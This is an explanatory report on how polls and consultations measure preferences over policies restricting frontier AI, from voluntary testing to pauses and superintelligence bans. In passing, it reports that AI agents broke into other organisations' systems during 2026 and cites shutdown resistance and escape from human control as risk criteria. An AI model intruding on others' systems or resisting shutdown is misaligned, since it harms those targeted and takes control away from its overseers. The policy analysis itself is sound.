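# Public and expert preferences over policies to restrict frontier AI development

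## The policy instruments and how preferences over them are measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do that work. Lawmakers worry that the resulting systems could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or that developers could lose control of them. They have proposed measures ranging from funding more safety research to banning some systems. Pollsters, political scientists and public bodies have asked citizens, AI researchers, companies and campaign groups which of these measures they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) argue in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules in line with citizens' preferences are more likely to be followed and to last.

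A law restricting frontier AI needs a criterion that is easier to measure than "most capable". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, singles out the models with the largest training compute yet, where these may also threaten national security. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the GPT-4 figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Compute is only a proxy for danger, but Belfield explains that it is useful because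 a developer can say before training how much it plans to use, whereas regulators often learn what a system can do only afterwards.

### What each instrument would require

A policy instrument is a specific way for a government to act on AI development. The six described here are ordered roughly from lightest to most severe.

Public funding of research on making AI systems safe places no requirements on developers and does not limit the pace of development. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research" in its open letter of March 2023, which is better known for demanding a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

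Under voluntary commitments, a developer promises to test, disclose or hold back, but faces no legal penalty if it breaks the promise. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the order's framework, in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to halt or pause development if their systems became too capable for their safeguards, and complains that none of the three has done anything meaningful to honour them.

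Mandatory standards are safety and security measures that the law requires before a developer may build or release a model. They vary widely in strength. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that law imposes disclosure requirements, obliging developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, goes further. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a covered model for 30 days before its first release, with a possible 30-day extension, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. Belfield sketches how a government might move from weaker to stronger standards. Companies would first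 notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, first to train and then to release.

A quantitative cap is a numerical limit on an input to AI development, such as training compute, chips or data-centre capacity. It applies regardless of how safe a developer believes its model to be. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states prohibit training above a compute threshold and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, while letting people keep using existing systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a comparable regime that could last for decades and would also restrict some research. SB 53 has a compute threshold too, but it requires paperwork from developers who cross it, whereas a cap would make crossing it illegal.

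A pause, or moratorium, temporarily halts some kinds of AI development, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The 2023 letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no such pause followed. A pause can also apply to an input to AI development, such as data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill dated 25 March, would halt construction of new AI data centres, and a draft from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes the 2023 letter in support.

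A superintelligence prohibition would ban building AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, September 2026), the leading American example, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

The order of severity is rough, and the labels are even less precise. Sanders and Casar's bill contains a pause as well as a prohibition, since advanced development would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of June 2026, would set mandatory standards, including audits and incident reports. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's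 work if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Severity also depends on where limits are set, since a cap far above anything a company plans to build would restrict less than a strict testing rule.

Even within a single bill, "superintelligence" has no settled meaning. Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentioned only systems that exceed it. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A survey respondent who supports "banning superintelligence" could have any of these meanings in mind.

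### One policy, seven ways of asking

Pre-release safety testing is a good example because pollsters have asked about it repeatedly and it exists in both voluntary and mandatory forms.

The simplest format is the single-proposal question, in which respondents say whether they support or oppose one policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* includes one about requiring AI companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful systems, with no arguments for either side. A pollster can also add a line of argument for each side. In a forced-choice question, respondents instead pick between two stated policies, sometimes with a "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, contains both formats for nearly the same policy.

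| What the AI Policy Institute asked about | For testing or review | Against, or for the lighter option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proposal: government experts test models for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Single proposal: a formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Single proposal: a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
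| Forced choice: required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Forced choice: formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |

A question about a single proposal can show that people find a policy acceptable, but not that they prefer it to an alternative, since a person may support testing, a cap and a pause all at once. A forced choice measures preference, but only between the two options offered. When 65% chose required review, they chose it over voluntary review, and a different alternative could have produced a different figure. Among the single proposals, a legal duty on companies drew 12 points more support than government testing already under way by agreement, so the stronger measure was more popular. Voters may have cared more about who does the testing than about how binding it is, but the wordings differ in too many ways to tell.

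In a ranking question, the respondent would put required testing, voluntary testing and a pause in order of preference. This reveals second choices, which are important for comparing policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people rank voluntary testing first and required testing second, 35% rank a pause first and required testing second, and 25% rank required testing first. Required testing has the fewest first choices, but it would win both forced choices, 60 to 40 against voluntary testing and 65 to 35 against the pause. Pollsters who publish one percentage per item leave out most of this information. An older survey, the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, had voters rank the priorities in a Senate plan for AI but mainly reported that 67% preferred monitoring to keep AI from adversaries. A ranking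 also doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so a respondent may find even their last choice acceptable.

Real laws bundle several features, and a conjoint experiment imitates this by asking people to choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. For example, one package on AI testing might combine required tests, a government examiner and international rules, while the other combines voluntary tests, a private examiner and national rules. Because the features are combined at random, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the choice, a quantity called the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Lundgren and Tallberg ran such an experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents. Their packages varied in whether regulation aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether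 it applied nationally or internationally. Each respondent saw nine pairs, chose one package from each and rated both from 1 to 7. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. People would accept almost any regulation but still had clear favourites, which a question about a single proposal can miss. The design requires simple packages, and none of the features tested corresponds to a cap or a pause.

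All of these formats rely on what respondents already know. A consultation survey first briefs people on the proposal, then shows them arguments for and against it, and then asks for a decision. For a testing requirement, a respondent might read how a government review works, rate the arguments that reviews catch dangerous models and that they slow American companies down, and then say whether Congress should require them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland used this method with 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Majorities in both parties found merit in the claim that regulation may harm innovation but still favoured five proposals before Congress. The format measures opinion after a few minutes of instruction rather than existing opinion, and the result depends on how fairly the organisers wrote the briefing.

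In expert elicitation, specialists answer questions that the general public cannot, such as how likely required testing is to detect a model that can help make a biological weapon. In the Delphi method, the experts answer in rounds. After each round they see the others' answers, usually without names, and may revise their own. Final agreement may come from good arguments or from deference to the majority, and the experts' written reasons are often more useful than the final average. The results depend as much on which experts the organisers choose as on what those experts say.

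Finally, a government can hold a public consultation of organisations, in which it publishes a draft testing rule and invites written comments on, for example, whether the duty to test should begin at 10²⁶ operations, who should run the tests, and what compliance would cost. The European Union was consulting in this way on its code of practice for frontier AI when Belfield wrote in September 2024. Replies to a consultation contain detail that an opinion poll could not gather. But they come only from those who chose to write, so counting them does not measure how common a view is, and a company with a stake in the outcome has reason to overstate its costs.

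### How answers mislead

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's June survey came from agree/disagree items: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it. All three statements called for caution, and none mentioned a downside. Acquiescence probably explains some of the gap between these figures and the 59% to 71% for testing, but some of it must come from the content of the statements, since an off switch, for example, is hard to oppose.

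Surveys usually reduce the effect of automatic agreement by including statements both for and against a policy. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI with three statements rated from 1 to 7. Two favour a slowdown and one opposes regulation that slows AI, so the researchers reverse the score for that one before averaging. A respondent who answers 6 to all three scores 4.7, not far above the neutral 4, because the reversed answer counts as 2. The same study's scale for banning advanced AI has three statements that all favour a ban, so the same respondent scores 6. Automatic agreement therefore inflates the average for a ban more than the average for a slowdown, which makes the two harder to compare.

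A non-attitude is an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no opinion beforehand. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 work on belief systems in mass publics. The June survey may contain an example. The AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that evaluates AI models, a basis in law. Only 20% said they were not sure, but it is hard to believe that the other 80% had a view of the office before they read the question. Their answers may still reflect a general view about safety or government, but they would probably shift easily with the wording.

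Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Someone may hold a firm opinion on AI and never vote on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their top two issues (reported in Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an NBC exit poll from that November's midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Salience very likely rose between the two polls, though by much less than a jump from 6% to over half would suggest. Naming AI as a top-two issue is a far harder test than agreeing that it counted, and the exit poll also included data centres, which people can object to because of their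 electricity bills.

### Who answers, and how precisely

Most AI polls use either opt-in or probability online panels. People volunteer for opt-in panels, often for small rewards. Organisers of probability panels invite people picked at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. The AI Policy Institute bought its respondents from opt-in panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability panel for its survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, and Verasight mixes random recruitment with online advertising. Pollsters weight the answers from opt-in panels, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and one worry for AI surveys is that people who fill in online questionnaires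 for rewards are unusually comfortable with technology.

The margin of error is how far a sample percentage is likely to be from the true one because of random sampling alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a proportion *p*, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, where it is about 0.98/√*n*. For the 1,007 people in the June survey, that gives 3.1 percentage points, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports the survey, gives 4.2. A pollster who allowed for weighting would be expected to report a larger margin, since uneven weights make estimates less precise. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin. Subgroups have wider margins because they are smaller. For the roughly 339 Republicans in the survey, the formula gives 5.3 points before allowing for weighting.

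Margins of error do not account for the bias of an opt-in panel or the effect of question wording. Results for the three single-proposal questions about testing differed by 12 points among the same respondents.

### Why worry does not settle the remedy

People who are equally afraid of AI can want different policies, and asking how worried they are doesn't reveal those differences. They may disagree about whether government tests can identify a dangerous model, whether a pause would provide more time or let China take the lead, and whose jobs or companies should bear the burden.

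In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 21% would choose a temporary ban on more powerful systems over mandatory standards. Even if everyone who chose the ban was among the concerned, 35% of all voters, or at least about five in eight concerned voters, were concerned but did not choose it.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier lean more strongly towards safety over innovation. They also found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs leaned less towards safety than others did, but more towards government over company control.

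The American parties show a similar reversal. In June, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, but 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported government testing for national-security risks. With about 350 people in each party, a nine-point gap in support is near the limit of what chance could produce, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. If the gap is real, it probably has more to do with views of Donald Trump than with views of AI. His government would run the tests, and 94% of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of him.

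## Polls on pausing AI or prohibiting superintelligence

Pollsters first asked Americans about an AI pause in the weeks after the open letter of March 2023. YouGov asked three versions of the question and found that between 58% and 61% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while 19% to 23% opposed it. On 21 April the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a similar question to an online sample and estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one.

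### Why the first two polls differed

| | YouGov, all three versions | YouGov, the version that gave a case against | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a pause | 58–61% | 60% | 51% |
| Oppose a pause | 19–23% | 21% | 25% |
| Neutral, unsure or no answer | | 19% | 24% |

Rethink Priorities modelled its question on YouGov's but tried to make it more neutral, to reduce demand effects, the tendency of respondents to give the answer they think the pollster wants. In one version, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added a short account of what other technology leaders thought.

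Mentioning the other side can't explain much of the gap by itself, because YouGov did the same in one version and still found 60% support. The remaining possible explanations are the number of signatories, the exact wording of the objection, and the people who answered. Rethink Priorities collected 2,444 usable answers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It then used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that estimates how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits, then applies those estimates to the country's actual mix of people.

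Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for unmeasured traits, and the Prolific sample was very hopeful about AI. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from it, against 9% in a Monmouth University poll from earlier that year. Much of this difference probably comes from wording, since Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves. But people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so if the sample was unusually optimistic, the 51% estimate of support is too low. Nobody randomly assigned the two wordings within the same pool of people, so we can't tell how much of the nine-point gap is due to each cause.

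The 2023 questions also did not specify who would carry out the pause. Rethink Priorities found no party difference in support for the pause, although Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The organisation suggested that people may have pictured companies pausing voluntarily. If so, some supporters of the 2023 pause would have opposed a law imposing one. The agency was also more popular than the pause, with 70% in favour.

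### The AIMS survey and people who agree with both sides

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the non-profit research organisation Sentience Institute, found higher support for a pause than either of these polls. In its 2023 supplement, which 1,099 American adults answered between May and July, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes the supplement.

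The answer scale explains part of the gap between this 69% and the 51% from Rethink Priorities. AIMS respondents typically rated statements on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "no opinion" option at the end. Anyone in the middle had to lean one way or choose "no opinion". Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, and 20% chose it. Among the people in its estimate who took a side, 67% supported the pause, almost the same as the AIMS figure.

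Acquiescence probably raised the AIMS figures too, and the survey allows a rare check on how much. 71% of respondents agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These figures add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both, at least 8% of them agreed with both statements. They almost certainly did answer both, because *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses this survey, averages each respondent's answers to a set of statements on both sides of the question.

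The overlap was at least 8%, and could be as large as 37% if everyone who agreed with the second statement also agreed with the first. Clear supporters, who agreed only with the first statement, therefore made up between 34% and 63% of respondents, and clear opponents, who agreed only with the second, made up between 0% and 29%. Clear supporters outnumbered clear opponents by 34 points whatever the overlap, because neither group includes people who agreed with both statements. So automatic agreement may have created the absolute majority for slowing AI, but it did not create supporters' lead over opponents.

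A simple model assumes that some respondents agree with every statement and the rest answer sincerely. The figures then imply that 8% agree with everything and that about 68% of the others support the regulation. The same correction would lower support for the pause from 69% to about 66% and for the ban from 63% to about 60%. The model is crude, since some people who agreed twice may have misread the word "oppose", and some may want only certain rules that slow AI. The correction is still smaller than the difference between the Rethink Priorities and YouGov results.

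### What respondents reject when they reject superintelligence

Other polls have produced figures close to the AIMS result for a ban. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stricter control of AI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters in the survey said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

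These questions describe different policies, so together they do not show that one opinion has held steady for three years. The AIMS statement concerned a ban. The AI Policy Institute asked about the goal of regulation, which a government could pursue with licences or compute limits as well as a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it after a safety proof, which is closer to supporting a very strict standard. People who oppose *companies* that build superintelligence may still want a government laboratory to build it, or may disapprove without wanting anyone sent to prison.

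Fear of extinction can't be the only reason for these answers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, but more than half opposed companies building superintelligence. Far more saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs (65%) or that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it (62%) than saw a high risk of extinction. People who object to superintelligence for those reasons might be satisfied by policies that don't reduce the risk of extinction, such as protections for workers.

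None of these questions offered mandatory standards as an alternative. When the AI Policy Institute included that option in a June 2026 poll, only 21% of respondents preferred even a temporary ban.

### Two policies in one question

The best-known figure from 2026 comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Sanders and Casar. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

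Data for Progress published the result a day after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about extinction, so respondents had probably answered before they could hear of his warning. They also answered before the bill was public; the Associated Press reported its unveiling on 23 September, two weeks after the poll came out. The 68% therefore supported the idea as a pollster summarised it, before opponents could criticise the bill's text.

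A question that joins two policies measures support for the pair. This helps predict how voters will react to this bill, because members of Congress will also have to accept or reject a package, but it reveals very little about support for either policy separately. Anyone who supports the package presumably likes at least one half of it, so at least 68% must like the pause, the prohibition or both. At least one of the two policies must therefore have at least 34% support, but the result doesn't establish anything stronger.

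In an extreme case, if 34% of voters wanted only the pause, another 34% wanted only the prohibition, and each group would tolerate the part it mildly disliked, 68% would support the package even though two-thirds of voters would reject each part on its own. The 25% who were opposed are just as hard to interpret. A voter who wants to outlaw superintelligence but thinks a general pause would ruin American companies has to answer "oppose", and so is counted against a prohibition she favours.

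The AIMS results make the extreme case unlikely. AIMS respondents judged the two policies separately, and 69% supported a pause while 63% supported a ban. If both percentages are of all respondents, at least 32% must have supported both policies. But those figures are from 2023 and concern a six-month pause, whereas the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a new federal agency had written its rules. Data for Progress could have settled the question by splitting its sample in three and asking one group about the pause, another about the prohibition and the last about both.

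Sanders was still asking for the two together on 2 December. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited polling on the Senate floor that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81% think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. Neither figure measures support for a pause or a prohibition. Someone who wants Congress to do more may want only the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act.

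### "Too fast" is a complaint about speed

Most of the large polls of 2026 asked about the pace of AI rather than a particular law. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five of them with their wordings.

| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | About right, or keep the current pace | Too slow, or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
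| Fox News, January | The use of AI in the United States | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What US companies should do about AI research and development | 55% (43% slow down, 12% stop) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | What US companies should do about powerful AI systems | 77% (47% slow down, 30% stop) | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | The development of AI technology in the United States | 64% | 27% | 8% |
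| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |

The AP-NORC survey has the soundest sample of those for which details are available. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 64% is therefore a good estimate of how many Americans would call the development of AI too fast, but not of how many want a pause. Respondents who say "too fast" have not said what speed they would accept, who should enforce it or what they would give up for it. The Fox News question was about the *use* of AI, so respondents needn't have been thinking about frontier AI. For example, a parent annoyed that a school has adopted chatbots could truthfully answer "too quickly".

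Fewer people want AI companies to slow down than think AI is advancing too quickly, at least when they can also choose to keep the current pace. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% of registered voters said AI was advancing too quickly, while in a YouGov poll for CBS News, 55% of adults wanted companies to slow down or stop. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and 41%. The gaps are only approximate because the polls covered different populations and were two weeks apart, with news about AI in between. Still, they suggest that a fair number of people, especially Republicans, think AI is moving too fast but don't want American companies to slow down.

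In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 49% of respondents said that AI development was too fast, but 69% supported a six-month pause. About a fifth of adults therefore supported a pause without saying that development was too fast. Perhaps they saw six months as a precaution with little downside. The agree/disagree format must also have raised support, since it offered no other policy to choose. Pollsters therefore can't infer support for a pause from answers about speed.

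### Slowing down and stopping

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it, and connects this to a belief that the country must compete with China. The description is fair, but only 43% chose "slow down." Adding the 12% who chose "stop" gives a 55% majority for slowing or stopping development.

About a week after the CBS poll, Quinnipiac found 30% in favor of stopping, two and a half times as many. The wording explains much of the difference. Quinnipiac's first two answers were to stop, or to slow down, developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". This condition gave respondents a reason to choose caution and made the halt temporary. The answers for keeping the current pace or moving faster did not include it, so respondents may have read them as going ahead with no evaluation. CBS attached no condition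 to any of its answers.

The two pollsters also asked about stopping different things. CBS asked about AI research and development in general, which would include a hospital's work on reading scans. No bill in Congress described so far in this report is that broad. Quinnipiac's "powerful AI systems" is much closer to frontier AI, and its "stop" is close to a pause that lasts until a condition is met. The 12% in the CBS poll is therefore a poor guide to support for a frontier pause. Quinnipiac's 30% is a better one, although its wording leans towards caution. In both polls, more people chose slowing down than stopping.

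Opposition to slowing AI depends on the available answers even more than support does. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% favoured slowing AI, 13% called a slowdown a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or gave no answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the CBS poll of the same week, 55% also favoured slowing AI, but 44% wanted to keep the current pace or speed up. Many people who would not call a slowdown bad apparently prefer the status quo when a pollster offers it as an answer.

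Republicans' answers varied most. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of them backed a pause with a prohibition, while in the CBS poll 41% wanted companies to slow down or stop. The CBS question offered the current pace as an answer, which probably explains some of the drop. Politics may explain more of it, since between the two polls President Trump publicly rejected calls for a slowdown and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. In October, 59% of Republicans still told The Economist's pollsters that AI was advancing too quickly, so if Trump changed their minds, it was about what to do rather than whether AI was moving too fast.

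The polls' wordings differ too much to show clearly whether concern about speed has grown since 2023. The share saying "too fast" was 49% in the AIMS survey and 64% in the AP-NORC poll, but 19% of AIMS respondents were uncertain, compared with almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll. Among people who gave an opinion, about 60% said "too fast" in the AIMS survey, 60% in the Fox News poll of January 2026, 65% in the AP-NORC poll and 76% in The Economist's poll. Any increase seems to have come mostly during 2026, when AI agents belonging to several companies broke into other organisations' systems.

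### Who commissioned the polls

Polls by advocacy groups don't consistently show more support for caution than polls by news organisations and universities. Organisations that campaign for restrictions have a motive to write questions that favour restrictions and to publish only the results they like, but if that motive strongly affected the results, their polls would show more support for caution.

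The highest figure for slowing or stopping AI in 2026, 77%, comes from Quinnipiac University, while one of the lowest for the share saying AI is moving too fast comes from a campaigner, Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. He launched a new organisation in September, accompanied by a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of them said AI was moving too fast, and that AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. Rethink Priorities, whose staff hoped their results would help efforts to reduce AI risk, deliberately wrote a less favourable question than YouGov's and got a lower number.

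Two YouGov surveys fit the suspicion that a client's choice of question affects a poll's result. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In 2026, YouGov's survey for CBS News found 55% in favor of slowing or stopping, even though worry about AI had, if anything, grown. Because YouGov did the interviewing both times, the client's choice of question is a natural explanation for the difference. CBS explicitly offered the current pace as an answer, and 37% chose it. But the surveys were also three years apart and used different samples, and only 14% chose the current pace when Quinnipiac offered it.

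Sponsors more clearly influence which policies people are asked about. All five polls in Hendrix's collection came from news organisations or universities, and none of the questions he quotes mentions a permanent prohibition. Most of the percentages for that policy come from the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Sentience Institute and Data for Progress, whose samples are not obviously worse than the others. But news organisations and universities have repeated the question about speed often enough to show how its wording affects the answers, and they have not done the same for a ban on superintelligence.

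## What voters choose when instruments compete

When a poll asks about a single proposal, such as a pause or a ban, people who back it are comparing it with whatever they imagine would happen otherwise. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll instead described three approaches to regulating AI and asked voters which they would prefer in each possible pairing.

Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, the companies that produce them would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, and the models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including the creation of bioweapons and escape from human control. Under the "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems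 more powerful than existing ones. Companies could build them only after more research had proved them safe.

The ban was therefore temporary, closer to a pause than to a permanent prohibition of superintelligence. But it covered more systems than such a prohibition would, because it would stop the next model that outperformed today's, even one far from superhuman.

| Pairing | All voters | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
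|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 14 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 13 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 19 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

### Standards as the Condorcet winner

An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner. Some sets of options have no such winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every voter has a consistent ranking. In the June poll, standards are the Condorcet winner because they beat both the ban and no regulation. They win a majority in both pairings even if every unsure voter is counted for the other side. The ban also beats no regulation. The order is the same among each party's voters.

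Standards were also the most common first choice. The published results list no separate sample for any of the three pairings, so every respondent seems to have answered all three. If so, at least 44% of voters chose standards both times, because 78% chose them in one pairing and 66% in the other. At most 21% can have ranked the ban first, and at most 8% can have ranked no regulation first.

These results rank only the options the institute offered. It did not include a cap on training compute, public funding of safety research or a slowdown negotiated with China, and voters might prefer any of these to standards. The institute separately asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, the closest it came to a negotiated measure. This proposal drew 55% support and 26% opposition, the weakest result of the eight single proposals in the poll. Voters had just read the objection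 that China would carry on without restrictions, so their answers are poor evidence of how much they would support an agreement that also bound China.

The AI Policy Institute didn't offer a combination of standards and a ban either, although a government could impose standards on existing models and forbid stronger ones. The bill from Sanders and Casar combines measures in this way, with its model reviews, pause and prohibition. Many people seem to want both kinds of measure. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. At least 16% must have given both answers, which is more than half of those who wanted development to stop. The institute's question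 would have made these people choose only one.

### How much a sample of 1,007 is worth

From the 4.2-point margin that the AI Policy Institute reports, one can work out how much precision weighting cost the poll. Solving the margin formula for the sample size, with *p* at one half, gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.042² ≈ 544.

The effective sample size could be anywhere from about 530 to 560, because the institute rounds its margin of error. The design effect, which is the ratio of the actual sample size to the effective one, is about 1.85. The institute weighted respondents by five traits and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks.

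This loss of effective sample size is typical of the institute's recent polls. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports surveys of 2,830 voters in competitive House districts in January (margin of error 2.4 points) and 3,969 voters in states with competitive Senate races in February (2.1 points). The same calculation gives effective samples of about 1,670 and 2,180. Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 8% in the House districts and 81% to 6% in the Senate states, close to the national result in June.

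With 544 effective respondents, sampling error is too small to change the winner of any of the three pairings. Standards lead the ban by 45 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points on that lead. Comparisons between parties are less certain. If weighting reduced precision as much within each party as in the whole sample, there were about 190 effective respondents among Democrats and about 183 among Republicans. Democrats chose the ban over standards eight points more often than Republicans did, but chance could produce a gap of that size, so the parties may not differ on that choice. Democrats also chose the ban over no regulation 17 points more often, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance, so the parties probably do differ over whether a ban is better than leaving AI unregulated.

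None of this accounts for the bias of an opt-in panel. The AI Policy Institute cites a 2023 check in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word and found similar results. That is reassuring about the panel in general, but the check covered different questions and took place three years earlier.

### Why a ban can win a majority and then lose by 45 points

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards, although the description of the ban was almost identical. Majorities in single-proposal polls, such as the 68% who backed a pause and a prohibition together in the Data for Progress survey, could also shrink if respondents were offered standards instead.

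Voters appear to care which AI policy the government adopts, not only whether it acts. If they cared only about action, the ban would still have beaten no regulation, but voters would have split roughly evenly between standards and the ban. Moreover, 17% chose no regulation over the ban and 8% chose it over standards, so at least 9% of voters would accept an unregulated industry to avoid a ban but not to avoid standards.

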